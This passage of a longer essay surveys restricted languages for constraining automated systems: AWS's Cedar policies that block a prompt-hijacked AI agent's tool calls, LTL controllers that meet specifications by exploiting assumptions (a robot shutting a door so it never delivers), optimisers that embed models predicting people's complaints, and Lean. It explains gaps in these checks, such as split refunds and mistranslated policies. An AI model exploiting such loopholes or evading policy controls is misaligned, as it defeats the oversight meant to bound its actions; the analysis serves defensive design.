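In December 2025, AWS introduced a service that uses Cedar to limit what AI agents can do. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced its full release in March. The service sits between an agent and the tools it calls, and blocks every call that no rule permits. If a malicious message hijacks an agent, the agent can still request a refund that the rules forbid, but the Cedar engine will deny it however the request is worded. The service also hides from the agent any tools that the rules would never let it use.

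Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks on the model's translations. The first uses a schema generated from the tools' descriptions to reject rules that mention nonexistent tools or inputs. The second uses the solver to look for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The service uses the findings to guide corrections. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figure.

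The second check is necessary because a small grammar doesn't prevent overly permissive rules. The shortest rule in Cedar, `permit (principal, action, resource);`, is well formed and allows everyone to do everything. The problem can also be harder to see. In one of AWS's examples, a rule grants a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 items, or if the customer has platinum status. The solver proves that this rule allows every discount request.

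But this check only catches rules that allow everything. If the condition were that the order is for at least one item, the rule would pass because it refuses empty orders. The vindictive hospital manager could also add a `forbid` rule that locks Carla out of the rota system. The solver would not flag it, because it would look like any other rule that withdraws one person's access.

Comparing a rulebook with its previous version catches more. Suppose a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited editions, and its author narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The rule now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The solver can detect that the new version is more permissive, but not whether the author intended that. A new rulebook also has no earlier version to compare.

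### How often drafted policies are wrong

Misplaced exceptions are also a typical error in translations from English. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company whose finance managers can pay invoices only in business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is on the company's own network. An obvious translation uses two rules:

```
permit (principal in FinanceManagers, action == IssuePayment, resource)
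when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in FinanceManagers, action == IssuePayment, resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

The second rule lifts both restrictions, so a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. Both rules are valid, and each allows some requests but not all.

Zhou and colleagues had two leading models write a Cedar policy for each of 375 test requirements, with one attempt per requirement and no feedback from a solver. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and a correct policy 33.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and a correct policy 30.7% of the time. A policy counted as correct if it passed a set of solver checks that other software had generated for that requirement, so some apparent failures may be errors in the checks. The figures do not measure AWS's service, which lets the model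 revise its drafts.

Specific feedback helps a great deal. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on Cedar got 42.9% right at first. It reached 64.0% when they gave it the checks that had failed and, where possible, a request that its policy handled wrongly. Reporting only that it had failed added two percentage points. But specific feedback is possible only if someone has already written down what the policy should do.

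Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to build that standard before any policy exists. Their system breaks the requirements into small conditions, each approved by a person or a second model. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into two kinds of limits, which are themselves Cedar policies. A floor specifies requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling specifies all the requests that it may allow. The model then drafts a policy, and the solver checks it against these limits and returns counterexamples until the policy satisfies them.

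With this method, a model produced exactly the right policy in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Three of the remaining runs did not finish. In the other 19, the solver correctly verified that the policy met its limits, but the limits themselves were mistranslated. In 16 of those, the only fault was a floor that required access the reference policy denied.

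Some errors arise even earlier, in the schema that defines the policy's vocabulary. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the schema only gives each user a role such as "band member", the rule lets members of any band download it. A schema that records who belongs to which band can express the intended rule. No later check can detect the error in the first schema, because the checks use the same vocabulary.

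A vaguer vocabulary can look more expressive. For a healthcare application, the directly written schema used broad actions and generic resources and could represent 189 of 208 test requests, but its policy decided only 51 of them correctly. AutoCedar's more specific schema could represent 181, and its policy decided 179 correctly.

Errors can also make a policy too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model turn 88 safety rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar, and replayed recorded runs of the agent. The policy blocked all 99 runs in which a manipulated agent tried to change a record, but also 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record during ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rates as broad coverage of the 88 rules. The agents may well have broken some of them even during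 ordinary tasks, since the benchmark had no safety policy of its own. But a single rule against all changes would have blocked all of these runs, so the rates don't distinguish a good policy from one that makes the agent useless.

### Judgments from outside the language

The payment rules above depend on `context.businessHours`, but nothing in them defines business hours. The application works that out and passes in the result. It can do the same with anything else it can compute:

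```
permit (principal, action == ReadRecord, resource)
when { context.riskScore < 20 };
```

The score might come from a table, from a program far too complex for Cedar, or from a learned model that predicts which employees will misuse patients' records. The solver can still prove that this rule never admits anyone with a score of 20 or more. It treats the score as an arbitrary number, however, so it cannot detect that the score is unfair or that an attacker can change it. In the extreme case, the condition is just `context.approved`, and the whole decision takes place elsewhere. The solver can analyse that rule almost instantly, and the analysis is worth almost nothing. (A learned model can enter an optimisation problem in much the same way, as a coefficient.)

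Some outside facts are also more trustworthy than others. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from an identity token that the agent cannot alter, while the order size comes from the agent. Cedar can restrict the values that an agent submits, but it evaluates each request separately, so an agent allowed to refund up to $500 can refund $400 twice.

In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about an agent's earlier actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can require a prior approval or limit a running total. The Dogwood interpreter evaluates these conditions against a log of events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra context field. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Cedar's analysis tools do not support the new conditions, so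 AWS kept Dogwood separate. According to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Dogwood rules can also call a service that judges the meaning of free text, which Cedar's own grammar does not allow.

The loss of analysis matters because rules about sequences are easy to get wrong. In an example that InfoQ reports, a policy caps an agent's transfers at $5,000, and the agent starts three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Changing one word, so that the policy adds up requested transfers instead, stops the third.

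## Temporal logic: common patterns of requirement and controllers that satisfy them in unwanted ways

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so AWS needed a second language, Dogwood, for rules about sequences of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older and more general language for such rules. Engineers use it to specify what robots, circuits and other machines should do over time. A solver can turn the specification into a controller, a program that decides what the machine does at each step. Surveys suggest that most requirements follow a few simple patterns, but solvers have produced controllers that satisfy even very simple specifications in ways nobody wanted.

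### "Always" and "eventually"

An LTL formula describes an endless run of a system, divided into steps. It starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as `ward` for "the robot is in the ward". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators for time:

```
X p      p is true at the next step
F p      p is true eventually, now or later
G p      p is true always, from now on
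p U q    q is true eventually, and p is true at every step until then
```

The formula `G ¬stairs` keeps a robot off the stairs, and `G (call → F ward)` makes it reach the ward at some point after every call. `G F ward` makes it visit the ward infinitely often.

Building a controller from such a formula is called reactive synthesis. The solver treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment, which is everything the controller does not command, including people and other machines. A formula is realizable if the controller has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does.

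For full LTL, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so each additional symbol can roughly square it. Many engineers therefore use a fragment named GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its central form is

(G F a₁ and … and G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ and … and G F gₙ).

Under a GR(1) specification, the controller must make each goal hold infinitely often if each assumption about the environment holds infinitely often. GR(1) also allows conditions on the starting state and rules that link one step to the next.

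*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives a time bound for GR(1) that is quadratic in the number of states, while *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010) gives an earlier, cubic bound. Because the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable, *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) calls the method singly exponential, although other papers call it polynomial.

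GR(1) cannot directly express `G (call → F ward)`, but a translator can encode it. A new variable, `owed`, turns on with each call and off when the robot reaches the ward, and the controller is given the goal `G F ¬owed`. In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, Maoz and Ringert automated the translation into GR(1) of almost all of 55 common LTL patterns. If those patterns represent what people want to ask, restricting queries to GR(1) to save computation excludes very little.

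### How many requirements fit a short catalogue

The patterns come from *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, a 1999 survey by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, who wanted to spare engineers from writing raw formulas. In their example, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Expressing this requirement in LTL takes six lines of nested operators. Their catalogue has eight basic patterns, and each can apply to the whole run or to part of it, such as the time between two events.

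They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, and classified each one by hand. The catalogue matched 511 of them, or 92%. Three patterns made up about four-fifths of the sample:

| Pattern | Meaning | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | every p is eventually followed by q | 245 |
| Universality | p is always true | 119 |
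| Absence | p never happens | 85 |

The 92% match rate is somewhat inflated. Dwyer, his co-authors, and their collaborators and students wrote 304 of the specifications. They wrote 139 of these after the catalogue existed, and all 139 fit it. Excluding those 139 lowers the match rate to 89%. The matches also include 49 specifications that fit only after the researchers added new variants of the response pattern. The researchers labelled the 44 specifications that did not match "unknown" and did not analyse them.

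The sampling method matters more for judging how much expressive power people need. According to the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, the call for contributions asked for requirements that existing verification tools might be able to check, so contributors had little reason to send in a requirement that no tool could express. As with the geometry problems, coverage depends on which requests someone decided to count.

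A later catalogue for robots shows how much coverage can depend on adjusting the catalogue. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derived 22 patterns from 245 requirements in robotics papers and tested them on 1,216 formulas from Spectra, a tool for designing robot controllers. Only 424 formulas, or 35%, matched at first. Another 127 only described the starting state, and 442 matched variants that the researchers then added. The researchers also restated 129 of the 155 formulas that referred to the past, using patterns about the future. After these steps the catalogue covered 92% of the formulas, and the rest were complex and matched no pattern. Spectra accepts only GR(1), so this sample, too, contained only formulas written in a restricted language.

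Space missions gave a similar result. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, formalised 116 published requirements, and 41 of them, again 35%, fit an existing pattern. Another 52 were variants, often because a rule applied only in a certain mode, such as safe mode. Five new patterns, including ones for mission phases and lost radio contact, covered 18 more. Almost all the requirements outside the old catalogues were still easy to state in LTL, so users needed more patterns but hardly any more expressive power.

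The five experts whom Etumi and colleagues interviewed wanted more than standard LTL offers. They said that a robot might enter a forbidden zone for a short, tolerable time, and that it should stop trying to reconnect after a while, but standard LTL has no clock and can't express these limits directly. They also wanted to write rules for every pair of robots in a swarm without naming each pair. They said that real requirements are rarely certain, yet only two of the 116 written ones mention a probability. People may leave requirements out of a specification when its language makes them awkward to write.

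Temporal logic can encode some time limits and some rules about pairs of robots. If every step lasts one second, a chain of sixty X operators can express a limit of one minute. For ten robots, 45 copies of a rule cover all the pairs, but this method doesn't work for a swarm of unknown size because the number of copies depends on the number of robots.

A short catalogue is also less restrictive than it looks, because these surveys count requirements one at a time, while a translator may be able to combine them. Cook's description of a computing machine consists largely of rules about what must happen at the next step, and these rules fit one of Menghi and colleagues' patterns for robot reactions. A translator with no limit on the number of patterns can therefore encode any computation that fits in a fixed amount of memory.

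### A delivery robot and a shut door

Suppose a hospital robot brings medicine to a storeroom, where a nurse has to take it. The robot can open and shut the storeroom door. An engineer writes this specification in GR(1):

```
assume   ¬nurse                          the room is empty at the start
assume   G ((shut and ¬nurse) → X ¬nurse)  nobody enters through a shut door
assume   G F nurse                       a nurse is in the room again and again
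ensure   G (deliver → nurse)             the robot delivers only to a nurse
ensure   G F deliver                     the robot delivers again and again
```

The engineer wants a robot that leaves the door open and hands over medicine whenever a nurse comes in. That controller satisfies the specification, but a controller that shuts the door at the first step and never opens it also does. No nurse can then enter, so the assumption that nurses keep coming is false, and the robot no longer has to deliver anything. Because it never delivers, it also never breaks the rule against delivering to an empty room.

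Both controllers are correct answers, so the solver may return either. The specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", so a controller fails only when the assumptions hold and a guarantee does not. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets hurt. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

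Making the solver human-blind would not help, because `nurse` is already just a variable that the environment sets, and the solver can find the shut-door strategy without any information about what a nurse is. The translation need not be at fault either, since each line matches what the engineer meant. The engineer overlooked only that the robot's own actions can determine whether an assumption holds.

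Existing tools have produced controllers of this kind. Majumdar and colleagues describe a six-cell maze with two robots, where a solver controls one robot and assumes that the other keeps visiting two particular corners. The obvious solution is for the robots to take turns in the narrow middle passage. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that in some runs moves its robot into one of the other robot's corners and keeps it there forever, and in others parks it in the passage, blocking the way.

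This has also happened on hardware. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a toy forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. The specification assumed that the forklift's station sensor reading would not change while it stood still, so the forklift could force another assumption to fail by stopping. The engineers understood this only after they made the tool label every controller action with the part of the specification that justified it. *Spectra* (2019), which describes the tool behind Menghi and colleagues' sample, calls specifications with this loophole a common problem.

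A controller can also exploit the failure of an assumption that it did nothing to break. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system can stop serving any planes at all and still satisfy the specification.

### Repairs and what they cost

GR(1) synthesis already closes part of the loophole, because solvers interpret the "if" between assumptions and guarantees more strictly than ordinary logic does. The controller must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a server that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted. In ordinary logic, the server can satisfy this specification by granting nothing, because no second request is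 then allowed and the assumption that requests keep coming fails. Under the stricter reading, the server violates the specification as soon as it misses a grant. But if it only has to grant each request eventually, the loophole returns, because there is no particular step at which it violates the requirement. The controller that keeps the door shut is accepted for the same reason.

Another remedy is to test the specification before using it. The tool replaces the guarantees with one that no controller can meet and runs the synthesis again. If the controller still wins, it can only have done so by making an assumption fail. The storeroom robot would win this game by shutting the door. The test requires one more GR(1) synthesis. Spectra's tools can then highlight a smallest set of assumptions that causes the problem, but the engineer still has to decide what to change. *On Well-Separation of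 GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) distinguishes several forms of the fault.

Adding the guarantee `G F ¬shut`, which requires the door to be open again and again, doesn't stop the robot from shutting the door forever, because the robot has to meet this goal, like the goal of delivering, only if the assumptions hold. A step-by-step rule such as `G (shut → X ¬shut)`, which never lets the door stay shut for two steps in a row, does prevent this. The robot has to obey it whether or not a nurse ever comes, and a nurse can enter whenever the door is open. However, the rule also prevents the robot from keeping the door shut overnight.

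Majumdar and colleagues changed the solver instead. Their algorithm accepts a controller only if, at every point in every run, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. It therefore rejects a controller that keeps a door permanently shut or parks a robot in the passage. The algorithm uses four nested loops to compute the states from which the controller can win, one more than ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but its worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states.

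Users could not have added this condition to their specifications. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a run in which no nurse ever comes may be acceptable, provided that one could have come. Whether one could depends on the other runs that the controller allows. Majumdar and colleagues show that neither GR(1) nor full LTL can express the condition, so switching to full LTL, which is broader but takes far more computation, would not have helped. The repair still lets the robot open the door for just one second a year, because the specification assumes that a nurse will sooner or later enter during one of those seconds.

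Other researchers want controllers that cooperate more with the environment. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks controllers by how far they help the environment to keep the assumptions, and looks for one that ranks as high as possible. It handles a much wider class of specifications than GR(1), but more slowly. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the repairs proposed by 2014 and found that each fell short on at least one of four aims: being correct, still trying when an assumption fails, still trying when success is not certain, and helping the environment to keep the assumptions.

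Users can also have the finished controller checked. Conner and colleagues synthesized controllers for four kinds of task, ranging from a coffee maker to a quadcopter flown in their laboratory. One of their ways of specifying retries after a failure produced controllers that could get stuck in a cycle and never reach the goal, although the solver had correctly reported success. An auditing program now searches each controller for such cycles and blocks installation if it finds one. It would reject the controller for the robot behind the shut door. The program can do this only because the user has separately specified the goal.

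### People and models misread the formulas

These loopholes are hard to spot partly because the formulas are hard to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) was the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. Over two years, learners and researchers completed three written surveys and one think-aloud exercise. They translated between English and LTL, and also judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula, which separates trouble with the notation from trouble with the ideas. The study found several misconceptions and concluded that they matter to designers of new languages as well as to learners.

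Menghi and colleagues describe a typical mistake. To make a robot visit the kitchen and then the office, an expert might write `F (kitchen and F office)`. The robot can satisfy this formula by going to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. To prevent that, the expert must add `¬office U kitchen`, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

The most common pattern in the 1999 survey is also easy to misread. A controller can satisfy `G (call → F ward)` with a single visit after ten calls, because the formula does not require a separate visit for each call.

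Specialists make such mistakes too. About ten of the 555 specifications in that survey were clearly wrong. Etumi and colleagues wrongly describe their rule for forbidden zones, `G (moving → ¬zone)`, as stricter than an older one, `G (moving → G ¬zone)`. They say the older rule lets the robot be in the zone at the moment it moves, but "always" (`G`) in LTL includes the present moment, so the older rule forbids that too. The older rule is stricter because it also keeps the robot out of the zone forever afterwards.

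Ready-made patterns remove some of these errors, but people still have to choose among them. Two members of Menghi's team independently tried to match 436 English requirements to the robot patterns. The patterns could express 370 of them. At least one of the two people found 102 of those ambiguous. For another 156, both considered the requirement clear but chose different patterns. They agreed on the remaining 112. Some of the differing choices may be equivalent, but many requirements were evidently less clear than they seemed.

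Language models now do much of this translation. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, gave two leading models English sentences from three collections and used a program to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference:

| Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |
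| Instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with deeply nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% |

Their own translator is small enough to run on a robot. For the first two collections, it picks patterns and places from a fixed menu, so it cannot produce a badly formed formula. On the mobile robot's instructions, a menu of eight patterns could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, although the researchers had designed the menu after looking at them. The translator got 80% right. Gaps in the menu can account for less than one percentage point of the 20% it got wrong, and nearly all the other errors came from choosing the wrong pattern or place.

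In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tried six models on 15 engineering requirements and had the models explain each formula in plain English for readers who do not know LTL. They also suggest drawing formulas as timelines. A timeline could show an engineer that the robot may visit the office first, but it would show the shut door only if someone thought to draw a run in which no nurse ever comes.

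## Optimisation models and how a model of people can enter as numbers

The specification for the storeroom robot represented a nurse as one true-or-false variable. Optimisation models describe people only with numbers and have no terms for what anyone thinks or does. A user can still include a detailed prediction of people's behaviour in such a model by writing a trained neural network as a list of inequalities.

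### Linear constraints and whole numbers

A linear program has numeric variables, constraints on those variables, and an objective to minimise or maximise. The constraints and the objective may only multiply variables by constants and add the results, so the language accepts 2x + 3y ≤ 12 but not xy ≤ 12. A mixed-integer linear program also restricts some variables to whole numbers.

To state the hospital roster in this form, let x(Carla, MonNight) be 1 if Carla works on Monday night and 0 if she does not, and likewise for the other nurses and shifts:

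```
minimise   300 × (Ana's shifts) + 200 × (Ben's, Carla's and Dev's shifts)

x(Ana, MonDay) + x(Ben, MonDay) + x(Carla, MonDay) + x(Dev, MonDay) = 2
    (the same for the other shifts, with totals of 1, 2 and 1)

x(n, MonDay) + x(n, MonNight) ≤ 1
x(n, MonNight) + x(n, TueDay) ≤ 1
x(n, TueDay) + x(n, TueNight) ≤ 1       for each nurse n

every x is 0 or 1
```

Without the last line, the solver could give Ben, Carla and Dev two-thirds of each day shift and one-third of each night shift. That also costs 1,200 euros and is perfectly even, but it can't be used as a roster. Solvers often start from a fractional answer like this, pick a fractional variable, and solve the problem again with that variable set to 0 and then to 1. In the worst case, each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the work.

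This language can state requests that the small roster language could not. The constraint x(Ben, MonDay) + x(Carla, MonDay) ≤ 1 keeps Ben and Carla apart on Monday without a ghost shift. To spread the nights as evenly as possible, a translator can add a variable at least as large as each nurse's number of nights and penalise it in the objective. Programs with yes-or-no variables are also on Karp's list, so they can encode any Boolean formula.

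### A neuron as four inequalities

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. In the type that Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, recommend for optimisation, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results and a constant to get a number x. It then outputs y = max(0, x). This function bends at zero, so no single linear equation describes it. If x always lies between −5 and 5, however, four inequalities and one yes-or-no variable z are enough:

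```
y ≥ x        y ≤ x + 5(1 − z)
y ≥ 0        y ≤ 5z               z is 0 or 1
```

Suppose x = 3. With z = 0, y would have to be at least 3 and at most 0, so z must be 1. The inequalities then make y equal to 3. Now suppose x = −2. With z = 1, y would have to be at least 0 and at most −2, so z must be 0, and the last inequality makes y equal to 0.

Writing these lines for every neuron reproduces the network exactly. Its output is then an ordinary variable, which can appear in the objective or a constraint. Fang and Serra contrast this with training, which keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the solver keeps the weights fixed and searches for the best inputs.

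### A roster that predicts complaints

Suppose the hospital uses past rosters to train a network that predicts which nurses will accept night shifts without complaint. In its simplest form, it has one neuron for each nurse:

```
a = (nights in this roster) + 2 × (complaints last year) − 2
y = max(0, a)                   predicted complaints
```

Ben and Dev each complained once last year, and Ana and Carla never did. The network therefore predicts one complaint for every night that Ben or Dev works, and none for Ana or Carla even if they work both nights. The manager adds 100 euros to the objective for each predicted complaint. Giving Ben or Dev both nights now costs 1,400 euros, and any roster that includes Ana costs at least 1,300. The solver returns the roster with Carla on both nights, the only one that still costs 1,200 euros.

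In the query, the neurons for Carla and Ben differ only in a constant, −2 for her and 0 for him. If the manager replaced every name with a number, the solver would return the same roster. It has optimised over a model of people without representing what a nurse or a complaint is.

Human-blindness excludes both concepts and data about people, but a restricted vocabulary excludes only the concepts. The constant −2 is data about Carla, so only a restriction on data could exclude it.

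Cedar takes an outside score as given, but an optimiser chooses some of the network's inputs, so it searches for the decisions with the most favourable predicted reaction. If the network predicted whether reviewers would approve a roster, the solver would optimise for their approval, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared. This search can do harm even if the predictions are accurate, because a nurse may stay silent out of fear.

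### Existing tools and the sizes they handle

Most of the published uses that Fang and Serra list concern chemical plants and power systems, but some involve people. Researchers have embedded networks that predict whether applicants will accept a scholarship, how much customers will buy, and how palatable a diet is. Gurobi's *Student Enrollment* reproduces the scholarship example with a logistic regression, a simpler model that predicts whether a student will enrol from two measures of academic record and the scholarship offered. The academic record is fixed and the solver chooses the scholarship, so it can direct money to the students whose decisions the money is most likely to change.

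Users don't have to write the inequalities themselves. Gurobi's package converts regressions, decision trees, random forests and simple layered networks, according to its *Supported Regression models* page. *MathOptAI.jl* (Dowson, Parker and Bent, 2025) and *PySCIPOpt-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) present similar open-source tools.

Fang and Serra used the problem of dividing an advertising budget among eight channels to test how large an embedded network can usefully be. Their largest networks had two layers of 1,000 neurons, or about a million weights, and they gave the solver up to 1,000 seconds. These networks predicted sales no better than much smaller ones unless the researchers removed most of the weights and retrained the rest.

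Exact encodings become difficult when a problem uses a network many times. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) describes a water treatment problem with about 89,000 yes-or-no variables for neurons. One exact method never improved on its starting solution, and another hardly did. In a planning problem with about 171,000 such variables, two exact encodings were still 4.81% from the best solution after three minutes. Gurobi's package found the best solution in about 96 seconds, and the paper's method, DCEmbed, took about 19. DCEmbed avoids these variables by splitting the network into a difference of two bowl-shaped functions and repeatedly replacing one with a straight-line approximation, but it does not guarantee the best solution.

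Solvers can handle much larger networks if the problem has no whole-number variables and a locally best answer is good enough. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, solved a power grid problem containing a network with 592 million parameters in three seconds. Their solver uses only the network's output and its rates of change, without representing the neurons as constraints. When they wrote out the neurons in full, solving problems with networks of more than a few million parameters exceeded the five-hour limit.

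### Optimisers find the model's mistakes

A solver that searches a model's inputs for the best prediction tends to find inputs where the prediction is too optimistic. Suppose ten rosters would each lead to ten complaints, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the solver picks the lowest, which is 8 unless all ten are 12, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. The manager will almost always expect eight complaints and get ten. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can happen even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

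Parker and colleagues exploited the effect in another test. They had a solver search for small changes to an image of a handwritten digit that would make a network misread it with at least 60% confidence. The networks they attacked read at least 95% of ordinary test images correctly.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often the effect leads to unacceptable decisions. In simulations of two chemical processes and a water network, they replaced one constraint with a learned model and checked the solver's decisions against the real constraint. Between 37% and 51% of the decisions violated the real constraint. A common safeguard is to tighten the learned constraint by a margin that covers the model's error on about 90% of random inputs. With this margin, 35% to 49% of the decisions still violated the real constraint.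 In further tests on the chemical processes, the margin covered the model's error on as few as 17% of the decisions the solver returned. It covered the error more often on random inputs equally close to the limit, so the low coverage was mainly due to the solver's choice of inputs.

They also prove that a margin of this kind guarantees nothing about the solver's decisions. In their example, a decision is a point (u, v) in the unit square, and it is acceptable if u + v ≤ 1. The learned model ignores u and accepts any point with v ≤ 1. A margin of 0.9 covers the model's error at 90% of random points and tightens the rule to v ≤ 0.1. If the objective favours large values of both u and v, the solver returns (1, 0.1), which is unacceptable because u + v = 1.1.

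Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, found suspicious answers in a published Gurobi example that sets avocado prices in eight US regions. The example uses a model of shopper demand learned from sales between 2015 and 2022, when the average price in the data was $1.14. With prices capped at $2, the solver set the price at $2 in seven regions and predicted a weekly profit of $45.84 million. When Zhu and Burer required prices and predicted sales to stay within combinations supported by the data, the predicted profit fell to $32.54 million. Nobody knows how shoppers would have reacted to the higher prices, so some of the difference may be real profit that the restriction gave up.

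Safer margins have drawbacks too. Thind and colleagues tried one that covers 99% of random inputs. For one type of learned model, it protected the solver's decisions but made the objective 20% to 26% worse. For neural networks, it still didn't protect the decisions well enough. Their own method tests the decisions that the solver returns for a sample of objectives and approves a margin only if few of them fail. None of the 22 approved margins they rechecked failed on more than 5% of new objectives, but approving one margin took 1,800 runs of the simulator. A hospital has no simulator for complaints, so each test would require staff to work a roster and the hospital to wait for objections.

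### What the defences would exclude

A limit on problem size would exclude honest rosters before it excluded small models of people. If each of the 760 nurses at Yamanashi could work any of three shifts a day for 30 days, the roster would have 68,400 yes-or-no variables. One neuron for each nurse would add only 760 more. The complaint model above needs no extra yes-or-no variables, because the objective penalises y. The solver therefore makes y as small as it can, and the constraints y ≥ a and y ≥ 0 are enough to give max(0, a). A manager could also run a huge network outside the solver and enter only three numbers per nurse, the network's predictions for zero, one and two nights.

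Another defence is to give every quantity a unit and reject any sum that mixes units. The manager could then add complaints to pay only by declaring a rate of 100 euros per complaint, which a reviewer might notice. But this rule checks only that the units match, so the manager could still label the neuron's output "expected overtime cost" and enter it in euros. Honest users would have to put a price on every soft preference, such as an even spread of night shifts. Neurons in the middle of a network have no natural unit, so a strict rule would also exclude learned models of reactors and pipelines.

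The hospital could restrict the data directly by requiring every constant to come from an approved table, such as the payroll or the list of shifts, and not approving complaint records. The rule would have to cover even the smallest constants, because a manager who is allowed to type in a penalty by hand can also type the −2 that singles out Carla. Managers therefore could not improvise penalties, and Ben could not have Tuesday off for a funeral until someone had entered his absence in an approved table.

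A ban on all data about people would exclude many problems, including scholarship planning and most pricing. Diehl's *Interfacing MCP with Combinatorial, Convex, and SMT Solvers* describes a prototype that uses a language model to turn plain-English requests into solver input. One request about restaurant staffing gives customer demand as 40% to 100% of capacity. That range is a crude model of customers, but the request makes little sense without it. Useful tables can also reveal more than intended. For example, to share a hospital's night shifts fairly over several months, a solver needs past rosters, which also show who has put up with the most nights.

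Reviewing the objective takes little effort, but it misses models placed in the constraints. The manager can remove the 100-euro penalty and instead require the total of predicted complaints to be zero. The objective is then the original pay bill, and the solver still gives Carla both nights. A reviewer who also reads the constraints could spot a single neuron but could not judge a million weights. Rejecting every unreadable network would also exclude most of the engineering uses. Inspecting the answer helps little in any one week, because the roster is one of the three that the original query allows.

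The hospital could write the model and let managers supply only approved data. That would keep out the complaint network, as long as the approved data contained no substitute for it. But a manager who wanted Ben and Carla on separate shifts would have to wait for someone to add that constraint to the model.

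## Lean: a language for nearly all of mathematics

Users of Lean can define almost any mathematical concept themselves and state theorems about it, unlike those hospital managers, who have to wait for someone else to extend the model. Lean can express Christiano's question about a person's considered judgment, as well as the inequalities and three-dimensional figures that the geometry language leaves out. People therefore restrict Lean mainly by limiting what counts as a proof, who writes the statement and which definitions the statement may use.

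### Statements, proofs and a shared library

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The proof is a complete record of the logical steps that lead from the axioms and earlier theorems to the statement, and Lean's kernel checks each step. People and AI models seldom write out these steps. Instead, they write commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "split into cases", which generate the steps. A tactic may be a long and unreliable program, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust it, because its output still has to pass the kernel's checks. The kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

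Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. In July 2026 it contained 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors. The theorems save work in proofs, and the definitions also determine what statements mean, since a Lean statement about prime numbers or smooth surfaces uses those terms as Mathlib defines them. Human experts check the definitions carefully.

### How a hard conjecture becomes trivial

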